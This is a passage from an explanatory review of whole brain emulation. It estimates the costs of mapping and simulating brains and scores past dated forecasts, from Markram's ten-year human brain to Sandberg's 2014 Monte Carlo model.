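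The human estimate has a more obvious problem, because Schons puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, more than the "tens of billions" he allows for the whole emulation. The $100 billion is at today's prices, so both figures can be right only if mapping becomes much cheaper before anyone builds the emulation.

Suppose the emulation costs $30 billion and half of that pays for the map. The map's price would have to fall from $100 billion to $15 billion, nearly sevenfold. Over 20 years, that means halving about every seven years, slower than the past trend of halving every five. However, the $100 billion estimate already includes the savings from having software do the proofreading, so the reduction would have to come from faster microscopes, cheaper tissue processing and cheaper storage. If the map would cost $480–720 billion today, as scaling the mouse figures by brain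 volume suggests, its price would have to halve roughly every four years.

The two figures could also be consistent if another project had already bought the equipment. Even then, one more map costing tens of billions could use up the entire emulation budget. Modellers might instead manage with maps of parts of several brains, but they would then lack the complete wiring that his own standard requires.

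In his mouse figures, the emulation costs three to five times as much as the first map. The same ratio would raise the total for a human emulation to $300–500 billion, which is within his tenfold overrun. At today's prices, a total in the hundreds of billions of dollars is more consistent with his figures than one in the tens of billions.

### The price of an hour of running time

The running cost depends on how many calculations per second and how much memory the model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a moderately detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. It leaves out long-term changes in synapses.

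A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. If the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second, each neuron needs about 3.45 million operations per second. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 per second. The total is:

(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the model's computation. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 67 trillion of the required operations per second, so the model would need about 209,000 of them.

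Most of these calculations are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second and their synapses are idle in between. The computer could update a synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations each time. At one spike a second, the synapses would need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The total would fall to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, most of it for the neurons. In theory, fewer than 5,000 H100s could handle that, although coordinating the spikes would take extra work.

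Memory determines the number of chips, because the state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory even when the synapse is idle. This takes about 3.5 petabytes, including the data needed for long-term changes and with some values stored at lower precision. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs about 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the memory to between 1 and 2 petabytes, or about 12,500 to 25,000 chips.

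These figures give a rounded range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running at the speed of a real brain would cost about $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. The low and central estimates both depend on deleting synapses, which nobody has validated in a detailed brain simulation. Without deletion, $80,000 an hour is the better estimate.

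Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but he assumes the simplest kind of neuron, so the agreement is partly a coincidence. For a mouse brain he estimates 20 chips, which would cost about $40 an hour. He warns that large simulations would still run slowly because chips spend most of their time moving data.

All these estimates assume that a few compartments per neuron are enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the emulation needs. About 15 H100s could do the arithmetic at the bottom of that range, but the top is far beyond any existing computer. Nobody has yet done the experiments that would narrow the range.

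The hourly price also excludes the computing needed to fit the model to data. Zanichelli and colleagues chose not to estimate this because it varies so much with the model and the method. Fitting means running a model, comparing it with recordings, adjusting the parameters and running it again. If fitting took 1,000 hours at full scale, it would add $40 million, and it could take far more hours than that.

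Even so, hardware would probably be a small part of the cost of a first human emulation. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model described above, and machines of this kind typically cost about $600 million, or 2 per cent of a $30 billion budget. But running costs may fall more slowly than computing prices in general. Over the past two decades, chips' processing speed has tripled every two years, while every two years memory speed has risen only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

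### The largest simulations so far

The estimate of $40,000 an hour assumes that a second of brain activity takes a second to compute, but large simulations have been much slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the figures for the two older runs in the table, and *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives the Fugaku speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the Fudan and Fugaku models.

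| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 simulator | 16 million | 128 billion | 34 seconds |
| K computer, Japan | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 seconds |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 120 seconds |
| Fugaku, Japan, 2025 (mouse cortex) | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds |

The Fudan model had 46 times as many neurons as the one on the K computer and ran about 20 times faster, but it had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain. The delay came mainly from chips waiting for signals from other chips. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of simulated brain activity would cost about $3.4 million, although Fudan's chips were less powerful than an H100 and would probably be cheaper to rent.

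The Fugaku simulation covered far fewer neurons in much more detail. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, divided into 86 regions, in which each neuron is a branching tree of compartments. The simulation used 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes, or separate computers, that make up Fugaku. Simulating an hour of activity would occupy nearly all of Fugaku for 32 hours, and the cortex contains only about an eighth of a mouse's neurons. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections between regions.

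The largest simulation by number of synapses dates from September 2026. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation reached only about 1 per cent of the nodes' theoretical peak speed, which again suggests that moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

The model's wiring came from MRI scans that divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks, each containing nearly 900,000 neurons on average. The scans set how strongly the blocks were connected, and the program chose the individual synapses at random. The team compared a normal version of the model with an epileptic one and found more irregular firing in the epileptic version. This comparison tested the general pattern of activity and provides little evidence about whether any particular neuron behaved like its counterpart in a real brain.

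Random wiring also saved memory. The program regenerated most details of each synapse from the same random seed whenever a neuron fired, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this cut memory use to about a third. The method works only if the synapses are random and never change. An emulation would have to store the wiring measured in a real brain, so it would need about three times as much memory. The simulation can run on as few as 4,608 nodes, so tripling its memory would take about 14,000 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Learning would require still more memory, but Feng and colleagues say they left it out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules for a whole brain.

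## Dated targets and what became of them

Schons's dates for an insect, mouse or human emulation are all still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. Other people set earlier dates for brain models and brain maps, and many of those dates have passed.

A target can be scored if it has a date, a defined result and a budget, all given in the original statement rather than a later retelling. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster can test whether the result was achieved. The budget matters because a forecast that depends on funding remains untested if nobody provides the money.

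### Henry Markram's ten-year brain

Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. At first he set no date for a model of a human brain. Fitzgerald (2006), in *Mind over matter*, reported that the project's "eventual goal" was a biologically accurate software replica of a human brain, and that Markram conceded this was more than a few years away.

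In July 2009, Henry Markram, director of the Blue Brain Project, told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to the BBC report by Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. The project had by then simulated parts of a rat's brain, and New Atlas described its next stage as the neocortical column, a small unit of the cortex.

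The claim had a clear date, 2019, but no budget and no test for whether it had been met. A dispute four months later showed why the missing test mattered. Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain and won a major computing prize for the work. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer to call it a "hoax", as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts. He thought IBM's model neurons were far too simple to count. By that standard, his own promise required simulating a human brain with realistic neurons, which nobody had done by 2019 or has done since.

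The target date also moved. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* noted in 2013 that Markram had been saying "within a decade" for years. On 23 January 2013, after a two-year contest, the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of two research awards of about a billion euros each. The funding was to run for ten years, so the new deadline was in effect 2023.

Markram told journalists that the project would be the "most powerful flight simulator ever built", showing every cell and connection in the human brain. Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience* gave the main objection, that much of what biologists believed about the brain's molecules, cells and circuits was incomplete or wrong, so a model built from it could stack one faulty assumption on another. For example, a chemical such as dopamine can drift away from the synapse that released it and act on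 a different one, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Markram answered that software can always be revised as new experiments come in. That is a good defence of a research tool, but it makes a target very hard to score, because the model is never finished and so can't be said to have failed.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which hundreds more soon signed. They objected to the project's narrow aims and its control by a few people, after its leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour) from the core programme. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project then dissolved its small executive board, on which Markram sat. It also gave up simulating the human brain as its central aim and concentrated on shared software, computing services and brain atlases.

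The project never received the full billion euros. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. It produced an online research platform called EBRAINS, a detailed atlas of the regions of the human brain, and coarse models of individual patients' brains that doctors have tested to help plan epilepsy surgery. None of these reproduces a brain neuron by neuron.

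Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) concludes that the project failed to meet its "ambitious yet vague goals", and adds that its reputation still puts people off brain simulation. The vagueness did as much damage as the ambition, because the original wording doesn't settle whether the project succeeded. Supporters can cite the platform and the atlas as successes, while critics can cite the lack of a simulated brain.

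Blue Brain carried on alongside, and its partial models of rat brains reached 4.2 million neurons, according to Schons, with the wiring partly assumed. A rat has around 200 million neurons, so the largest model had about 2 per cent as many neurons as a rat's brain and about one twenty-thousandth as many as a human's. In March 2025 Mindplex's *Open Brain Institute launches digital brain research program* reported that a new non-profit was building on the project so that other scientists could create and test their own digital brain models.

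People often overstate how strongly this case shows that money doesn't help. Only part of the budget paid for new measurements of brains, and in 2013 no method existed for collecting most of the data a faithful model would need. The case does show that a funder can make a very large award for a target that nobody has defined.

### The worm forecasts of 2011

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the opposite case, since its nervous system is tiny and efforts to simulate it have had almost no money. In a 2011 blog post, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans*, Jeff Kaufman found three attempts at a complete simulation, by the University of Oregon (about 1997), a Japanese group (about 1998) and Hiroshima University (about 2004). All three filled the gaps in their data with guesswork or automated searches. The Hiroshima worm recoiled from a virtual poke on the head, but, as Asterisk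 explains, its makers had used machine learning to find settings that produced this response.

Kaufman concluded that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away, and he explained his estimate in the comments. Biologists had spent 25 years on the worm and might need ten more. If the worm required a hundredth of the discovery needed for a human, human emulation would take 3,500 years, or 350 with ten times the effort. A reader objected that the Human Genome Project had also looked hopelessly slow while its scientists were still developing their methods. Kaufman acknowledged that his estimate had "very wide error bars".

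David Dalrymple, a young researcher at MIT whose project became known as Nemaload, was one of the people who replied to him. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. He planned to get the missing information from living worms. Using optogenetics, he would disturb individual neurons with light thousands of times and record how the rest of the network reacted, while a statistical program chose the next disturbance.

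He expected to finish in two to three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Suprised" (his spelling) if the problem was still open in 2020. When another reader asked for a more precise forecast, he gave a 76 per cent chance of a complete functional simulation by 8 June 2014 and a 99.8 per cent chance by 1 January 2020.

The second figure left a 0.2 per cent chance of failure over eight years. When challenged, Dalrymple divided this into 0.04 per cent for a disaster that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16 per cent for the worm turning out to be too difficult. He accepted that this was probably the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long your own projects will take, but said that knowing about the fallacy didn't make it go away.

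Both forecasts failed. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Dalrymple scored 0.76² = 0.58 on the first forecast and 0.998² = 0.996 on the second. Answering "50 per cent" both times would have scored 0.25 on each. He deserves credit for stating probabilities and exact dates, which hardly anyone else in this field has done.

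He did not define the result. When asked how to judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional", he replied that his own test was whether it felt satisfying to him, and that writing an objective one would take months. A reader entered both forecasts on PredictionBook, a public website for recording predictions, and according to a later comment they were marked wrong. Links in the original thread show that the forecasts were recorded, although the 2021 post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* states that nobody did so. The missing definition made no difference, because no worm model came close enough to success for anyone to dispute the outcome.

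OpenWorm, the other project of that period, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a new year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, joined him, and they recruited volunteers to build an open-source model cell by cell, hoping that behaviour would emerge from the details. The Register (2014) counted 36 contributors to the code and reported that the project had got as far as simple crawling.

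In spring 2014 OpenWorm asked the public for $120,000 to build WormSim, an interactive worm that anyone could open in a web browser. According to its own timeline, it had raised $121,000 by 19 May. Next Nature's *OpenWorm the First Digital Organism* (2014) gave the release date as a year away. This small target was better specified than the European one because it had a date, a product that backers could look at and a budget that donors paid in full.

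Backers received part of what they paid for. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *OpenWorm* describes the WormSim site as "the beginnings" of a simulation that the public could use in a browser. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be. Ten years later Asterisk found no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain and attributed this to a lack of data.

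### Did money or difficulty stop the worm projects?

Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012. He later wrote that with $1 million of initial funding he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did. The 2021 post concluded that the necessary recording technology was undeveloped and that funding was lacking.

Readers on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the post, then argued over which of the two mattered more. One compared emulating the worm to landing a rocket on its tail. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a booster until 2015, and he suspected that the delay came from a lack of funding rather than any great technical obstacle. Another reader replied that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed that way in 1993 on a budget of $60 million. This supports his argument, since a team with funding succeeded 22 years before SpaceX, although the DC-X only made short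 hops at low altitude.

Another reader thought OpenWorm had realistic goals and unrealistic funding, and the Human Brain Project the reverse. The reader asked what the EU could have achieved by giving OpenWorm $50 million over three years. OpenWorm's crowdfunding campaign had raised roughly a ten-thousandth of the EU's award to the Human Brain Project. Others doubted that money alone would have been enough. One thought OpenWorm had tried to be a general platform for biologists and had failed because of the complexity.

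The history of the instruments supports the doubters, at least for the early years. For decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to place an electrode on it by hand, and a skilled person could measure about three neurons at once. According to Asterisk, a brighter family of calcium sensors appeared between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes fast enough to follow activity in living tissue arrived in 2014 and 2015, all after Dalrymple had left. The article's author is building a worm simulation and so has an interest in saying that the time is now right, but that doesn't change the dates of these inventions.

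Andrew Leifer's group has since made the kind of measurement that Dalrymple had planned, switching on neurons in the worm's head with light and watching how others responded. An early version of the resulting atlas, which a reader quoted in the same discussion, covered 10,438 pairs of neurons. That was roughly 11 per cent of the approximately 91,000 pairs that the worm's 302 neurons can form, counting each direction separately. The measured connections differed from those the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel outside the synapses. A model built only from the 1986 wiring diagram would have got those connections wrong however much its makers spent on programming.

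Dalrymple's own explanation is that he was overconfident about how easy the work would be and even more overconfident that others would continue it. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw hardly any work on it beyond the occasional student's summer placement. Academics had good reasons to stay away. The project needed advances in at least six fields at once, from worm genetics to computer vision, and its final result would mainly confirm what most biologists already believed, that neural activity encodes learned behaviour. A half-finished machine would have produced little worth publishing, and medical funders saw no obvious link to human disease.

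If he is right, a general increase in neuroscience funding would have done little to advance emulation of the worm, because academics would have spent it on other things. Somebody would have had to pay specifically for the unglamorous work of building the whole machine. A million dollars would probably have kept Nemaload going, but the project would have been very unlikely to meet its June 2014 deadline with the sensors then available. Steady funding through the 2010s might well have produced the atlas some years earlier, but it is impossible to say whether it would have produced an emulation by 2020.

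### Worm models in 2026

The most complete model today is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024. It connects detailed model neurons, each divided into compartments, to a virtual body in a three-dimensional environment. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one specific kind of behaviour and warns against treating it as a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

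Other groups leave out the biology and train neural networks on recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks that were trained on data from 284 worms and can predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. These networks are simulations rather than emulations because they receive no sensory input and don't control a body.

OpenWorm's software is now used to test whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries, which its founders didn't plan. Its c302 program generates models of the worm's neurons and muscles from the measured wiring, at several levels of detail. *EurekaBench* (2026) sets AI systems six problems in c302. They can inject current into chosen neurons, cut connections and change synapse strengths, then study the resulting activity.

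In 2014, Kaufman proposed a proper test. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group in another, scan both groups, and check whether the simulated worms behave like the ones they came from. The simulated worms should also be able to learn something new. No model has passed. The models that existed in 2014 could not learn because they kept the strength of every connection fixed, and none took those strengths from an individual worm.

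### Ray Kurzweil and the 2045 Initiative

Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has given the best-known dates for uploading, the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he expected that by the early 2040s tiny robots could enter a living brain and copy the data that make up a person's memories and personality.

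Kurzweil's date has slipped by only a few years in almost two decades, whereas Markram's stayed about ten years ahead for as long as he repeated it. That doesn't necessarily make Kurzweil's date accurate. He derives his dates mainly from long-term trends in computing and scanning, and nobody has built the robots the scan depends on. He gives no budget and no test for whether a copy is faithful. His target, an individual emulation, is also the hardest kind.

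Second-hand versions of Kurzweil's forecasts can differ from the originals. In the 2011 worm discussion, one reader gave his date for brain emulation as 2025 and thought it only "a bit overoptimistic". The reader may have been thinking of a separate forecast from the 2005 book, that scientists would have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Kurzweil didn't predict uploading by 2025, so it would be wrong to count that date as one of his failed forecasts.

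Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a schedule in four stages:

- between 2015 and 2020, a robot body that a person controls through a brain–computer interface
- between 2020 and 2025, a robot body that can house a transplanted human brain at the end of a person's life
- between 2030 and 2035, an artificial brain that can receive a person's personality
- between 2040 and 2045, a body made of something like a hologram

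Two of these deadlines have passed. Paralysed patients have used brain implants to move robotic arms, but this is well short of controlling a complete second body, so the first stage is at best a partial success. The second stage has failed, since nobody has kept a human brain alive in a machine. The schedule has firm dates and fairly concrete results, but no published cost for any stage. The two remaining stages are much less well defined, particularly the third, whose success would depend on someone judging whether a personality had really been transferred.

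### Targets that researchers hit

In January 2009, six months before Markram's TED talk, a large group of neuroscientists published a far more modest proposal, to map how the regions of the mouse brain connect. In *A Proposal for Mouse Connectivity Project*, a post about their paper, Modha (2009) wrote that the project would take five years and cost less than $20 million.

The method was already routine. A technician injects a tracer or a harmless virus into one spot in a mouse's brain, and neurons there carry it along their branches to wherever the branches lead. The technician then slices and photographs the brain, and repeats the process with other spots in other mice until the injections cover the whole brain. The budget could be so small because the resulting map shows which regions connect and how strongly, but not which neuron connects to which. Wellcome's estimates for a map of every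 synapse in the mouse brain are 400 to 1,100 times as high.

The Allen Institute published a map of this kind in April 2014, five years and three months after the proposal, which Michael Hawrylycz and Allan Jones of the institute had co-written. The proposal was almost exactly right about the date and the result. The $20 million figure is harder to judge, because the map came from the institute's own programme rather than the coordinated national effort the proposal called for. Modellers still use the map. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, the team behind the 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer drew on it.

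MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, had a harder target. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, committed about $100 million in 2016 for roughly five years of work. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* names the NIH BRAIN Initiative as a second sponsor. The teams released the images and automatic tracings in 2021, about on time, and the main papers followed in 2025.

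The MICrONS teams met their imaging target, but most of the tracings still need proofreading five years after their release, so how well the programme did depends on what counts as a map. IARPA also hoped that the programme, whose full name is Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, would find principles in the cortex for better machine learning. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, has built what he calls a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, but there is no agreed way to tell whether IARPA's hope came true.

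The first complete map of an adult fly's brain is the clearest success in the field. Scientists at 127 institutions published it in October 2024 after spending five years digitising the wiring, according to Schons. It is better evidence of what mapping projects can achieve than of how well their timing can be forecast, since people remember the project for its result and not for a deadline. Other researchers soon used the map. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from the same year that used simulations of fly wiring to identify a circuit behind the rhythm of walking.

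All three successful projects began with a method that already worked on a smaller scale. The MICrONS teams had to invent a good deal, but others had already imaged and traced small blocks of cortex. Markram and Dalrymple, by contrast, both needed measurements that nobody knew how to make. Three successes chosen in hindsight can't be used to estimate a success rate. All three are also maps, and nobody has yet met a target for a working emulation, even late.

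### Targets still open

BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, has the largest public target, which is to map a whole mouse brain by about 2033. In 2023 it awarded about $150 million over five years to 11 projects. The first phase, to 2028, is meant to show that methods for mapping mammalian brains can be scaled up. One of the biggest grants, $33 million, went to a team from Harvard, Princeton, Google and elsewhere to map 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory.

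The 2028 goal is to map 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. If the team finishes on time, somebody would have to map the remaining 490 cubic millimetres in the next five years to meet the 2033 goal, which is 49 times as much tissue in the same amount of time. The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which pays for the programme, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The 2028 goal can be judged fairly because it has a defined result and its money has already been awarded. The 2033 goal depends on a second phase, at a time when the parent budget has fallen by more than half, so a miss might be due more to Congress's funding decisions than to the technology.

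Eon Systems, which announced a fly emulation in March 2026, is openly working towards a human one, with the mouse as an intermediate step. Journalists who examined the fly claims disagreed with them. The Verge's headline, cited in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), was "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". There is no accepted test for an emulation, so a company can declare success whenever it chooses. If Eon sets a date for a mouse emulation, outsiders will be able to check whether it was met only if the company also names a test they can run and releases enough of the model for them to run it.

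The newest target comes from Stanford, where scientists plan to build a digital twin of the human brain with money from private donors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, covered the plan in November 2026, and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute summarises it on its website. The scientists will spend five years collecting MRI scans and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields of large groups of active neurons, and will train the model on the results. The target date of about 2031 is for collecting the data, not for finishing the model.

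Neither technique can pick out single neurons, so the Stanford model would be a simulation and would not compete with the maps described above. Similar models already exist. *EurekaBench* also uses one called TRIBE v2, which predicts how a person's brain will respond to video, sound or text at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each point represents nearly 800,000 of them. Stanford's team could make its target testable by stating how much its model should outperform existing ones.

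### The scores

Each row uses the original terms of the target where they exist.

| Target and year set | Date | Defined result | Budget | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain model (Markram, 2009) | 2019 | No test | None stated | Missed |
| Human Brain Project (2013) | 2023 | Vague; changed in 2015 | About €1 billion promised, €607 million spent | No simulated brain; software, atlas and patient models |
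| Complete worm simulation (Dalrymple, 2011) | 76% by June 2014, 99.8% by January 2020 | His own satisfaction | None stated | Missed both dates |
| WormSim (OpenWorm, 2014) | 2015 | An interactive worm in a browser | $120,000, raised in full | Partly delivered |
| Uploading (Kurzweil, 2005) | End of the 2030s, later the early 2040s | No test | None | Open |
| 2045 Initiative (2011) | 2020, 2025, 2035 and 2045 | Fairly clear for the first two stages | None published | First stage partial at best, second missed, two open |
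| Coarse mouse wiring map (2009) | 2014 | Clear | Under $20 million | Met three months late; cost untested |
| MICrONS cubic millimetre (2016) | About 2021 | Clear for the map, vague for machine learning | About $100 million | Imaged and traced on time; proofreading unfinished |
| BRAIN CONNECTS (2023) | 2028 and about 2033 | Clear | About $150 million for the first phase | Open; parent budget cut |
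| Stanford digital twin (2026) | About 2031, for the data | No public test | Private donations | Open |

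## Forecasts that give a range of dates

Markram and Itskov promised results by particular years. Other forecasters have given a range of years, often with probabilities, and stated their assumptions. Readers can change one of these assumptions and see how far the date moves, often by decades.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Their dates are only for when a project with a given budget could first afford a computer that can run a human brain at full speed.

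The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biology it has to model. Sandberg and Bostrom described eleven levels of detail, from broad descriptions of what the brain does down to quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels, they multiplied the number of parts by the calculations each part needs per update and the number of updates per second. The electrophysiology level tracks voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron. For this level, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 calculations per compartment per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²² calculations a second.

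They then projected the price of computing. If a dollar buys *p* calculations a second today, and that figure grows tenfold every *d* years, a project with a budget of *B* dollars can afford *C* calculations a second after *d* × log₁₀(*C* ÷ *pB*) years. From past prices, they estimated *d* at 6.4 years for ordinary computers and 3.7 years for supercomputers. A budget a thousand times larger therefore brings the date forward by 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 years for supercomputers.

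| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Years at $1 million (faster trend, slower trend) | Years at $1 billion (faster trend, slower trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008, 2023 | already past |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019, 2042 | 2008, 2023 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033, 2068 | 2022, 2049 |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044, 2087 | 2033, 2068 |
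| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111, 2201 | 2100, 2182 |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need one of the three levels in the middle of the table. Two expected a coarser model to be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to track the state or position of protein complexes inside cells. For a $1 million project, the three middle levels give dates ranging from 2019 to 2087.

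Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrophysiology level is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the slower trend, meeting the human date depends on the billion-dollar budget.

### How the hardware dates have held up

On the slower trend, $1 million should have bought 10¹⁵ calculations a second by 2023. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used above, $1 million now pays for 14 H100 chips for four years. Together they perform just under 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the slower trend was about right. AI chips are considerably faster at less precise arithmetic, so hardware may even be ahead of the trend for models that don't need high precision.

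The faster trend was already wrong when Sandberg and Bostrom published it. It implies that $1 billion could have bought 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2008. They note that Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ that May. For the trend to hold, $1 billion would have had to buy nearly 600 Roadrunners at $1.7 million each, far below the price of any leading supercomputer. The earliest dates in the table, such as 2019 for spiking neurons, all rely on this trend.

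Memory has also fallen behind the roadmap, which projected that $1 million would buy 10 petabytes by 2019, enough for emulation at the electrophysiology level. The supercomputer El Capitan has about half that much fast memory and cost several hundred times as much. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the price covers the whole machine and slower memory is much cheaper.

Estimates of the computing a brain needs have changed too. The five-compartment human model described earlier needs about 700 times fewer calculations than the roadmap's electrophysiology level, for which Sandberg and Bostrom assumed around 10,000 compartments per neuron. If five compartments are enough, the date when a billion dollars would buy the necessary computing moves from 2049 to about 2031 on the slower trend.

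The date when computers become powerful enough to run an emulation can be a poor guide to when one will exist, as insects show. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers could already run a fairly coarse model of a honeybee's 950,000 neurons, and they saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated even the much simpler worm.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

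*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added the requirements that the hardware dates leave out. Sandberg assumed that human emulation needs enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a way to scan at least one human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result, and the spread of results is the forecast.

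Each run first calculates the hardware date, the first year in which a given budget buys enough computing for an emulation. The program picks a level of detail, usually at or near electrophysiology, and looks up the computing it requires. It then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Budgets of $1–10 million, $10–100 million and $100 million to $1 billion are equally likely, so the median is about $32 million. Finally, it picks a future path for the price of computing. Sandberg generated these paths by resampling historical data and fitting S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off.

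In Sandberg's model, the clocks for scanning and neuroscience both start in the year when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. He placed that year somewhere in the 30 years after 2014. He allowed about a decade for scanning because he considered it mostly engineering and had the Human Genome Project in mind. The time from the start to a successful scan follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative values made positive. For neuroscience he used a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take.

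The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

*T*(emulation) = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

Suppose one run gives a research start of 2030, 12 years for scanning, 25 years for neuroscience, and a hardware date of 2060. The scan is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055, but the emulation has to wait until 2060 for the hardware, so faster scanning would not bring it sooner in that run.

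Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives, it does so by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. At least one review from 2026 credits the 2064 figure to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from Sandberg's paper.

Sandberg's 2064 date assumes that emulation eventually arrives, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. In 20 per cent of his scenarios, computing never becomes cheap enough. If those count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and it does not reach 50 per cent until about 2072. Sandberg warns against treating the 20 per cent as a serious estimate. He also assumes that researchers can work out how to turn a scan into a model. If the chance of that were only 70 per cent, the chance of an emulation by 2064 would fall further, from 40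 to 28 per cent.

Hardware arrives last in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If hardware is last, there should be plenty of warning, because smaller animals' brains will run on computers years before a human one can. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of apparent stagnation. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run a very large number of copies of the first emulation immediately.

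The model is weakest in its treatment of scanning. Its budget covers only computing and leaves out the cost of scanning, although mapping a human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's methods. The bell curve also gives a nearly one-in-four chance that researchers scan a human brain within five years of starting, which is hard to reconcile with the 190,000 microscope-years that electron microscopy would need. Twelve of the 30 possible starting years have now passed without an industrial effort to scan a human brain at the level of synapses, so an updated version of the model would have to drop many of its early scenarios.

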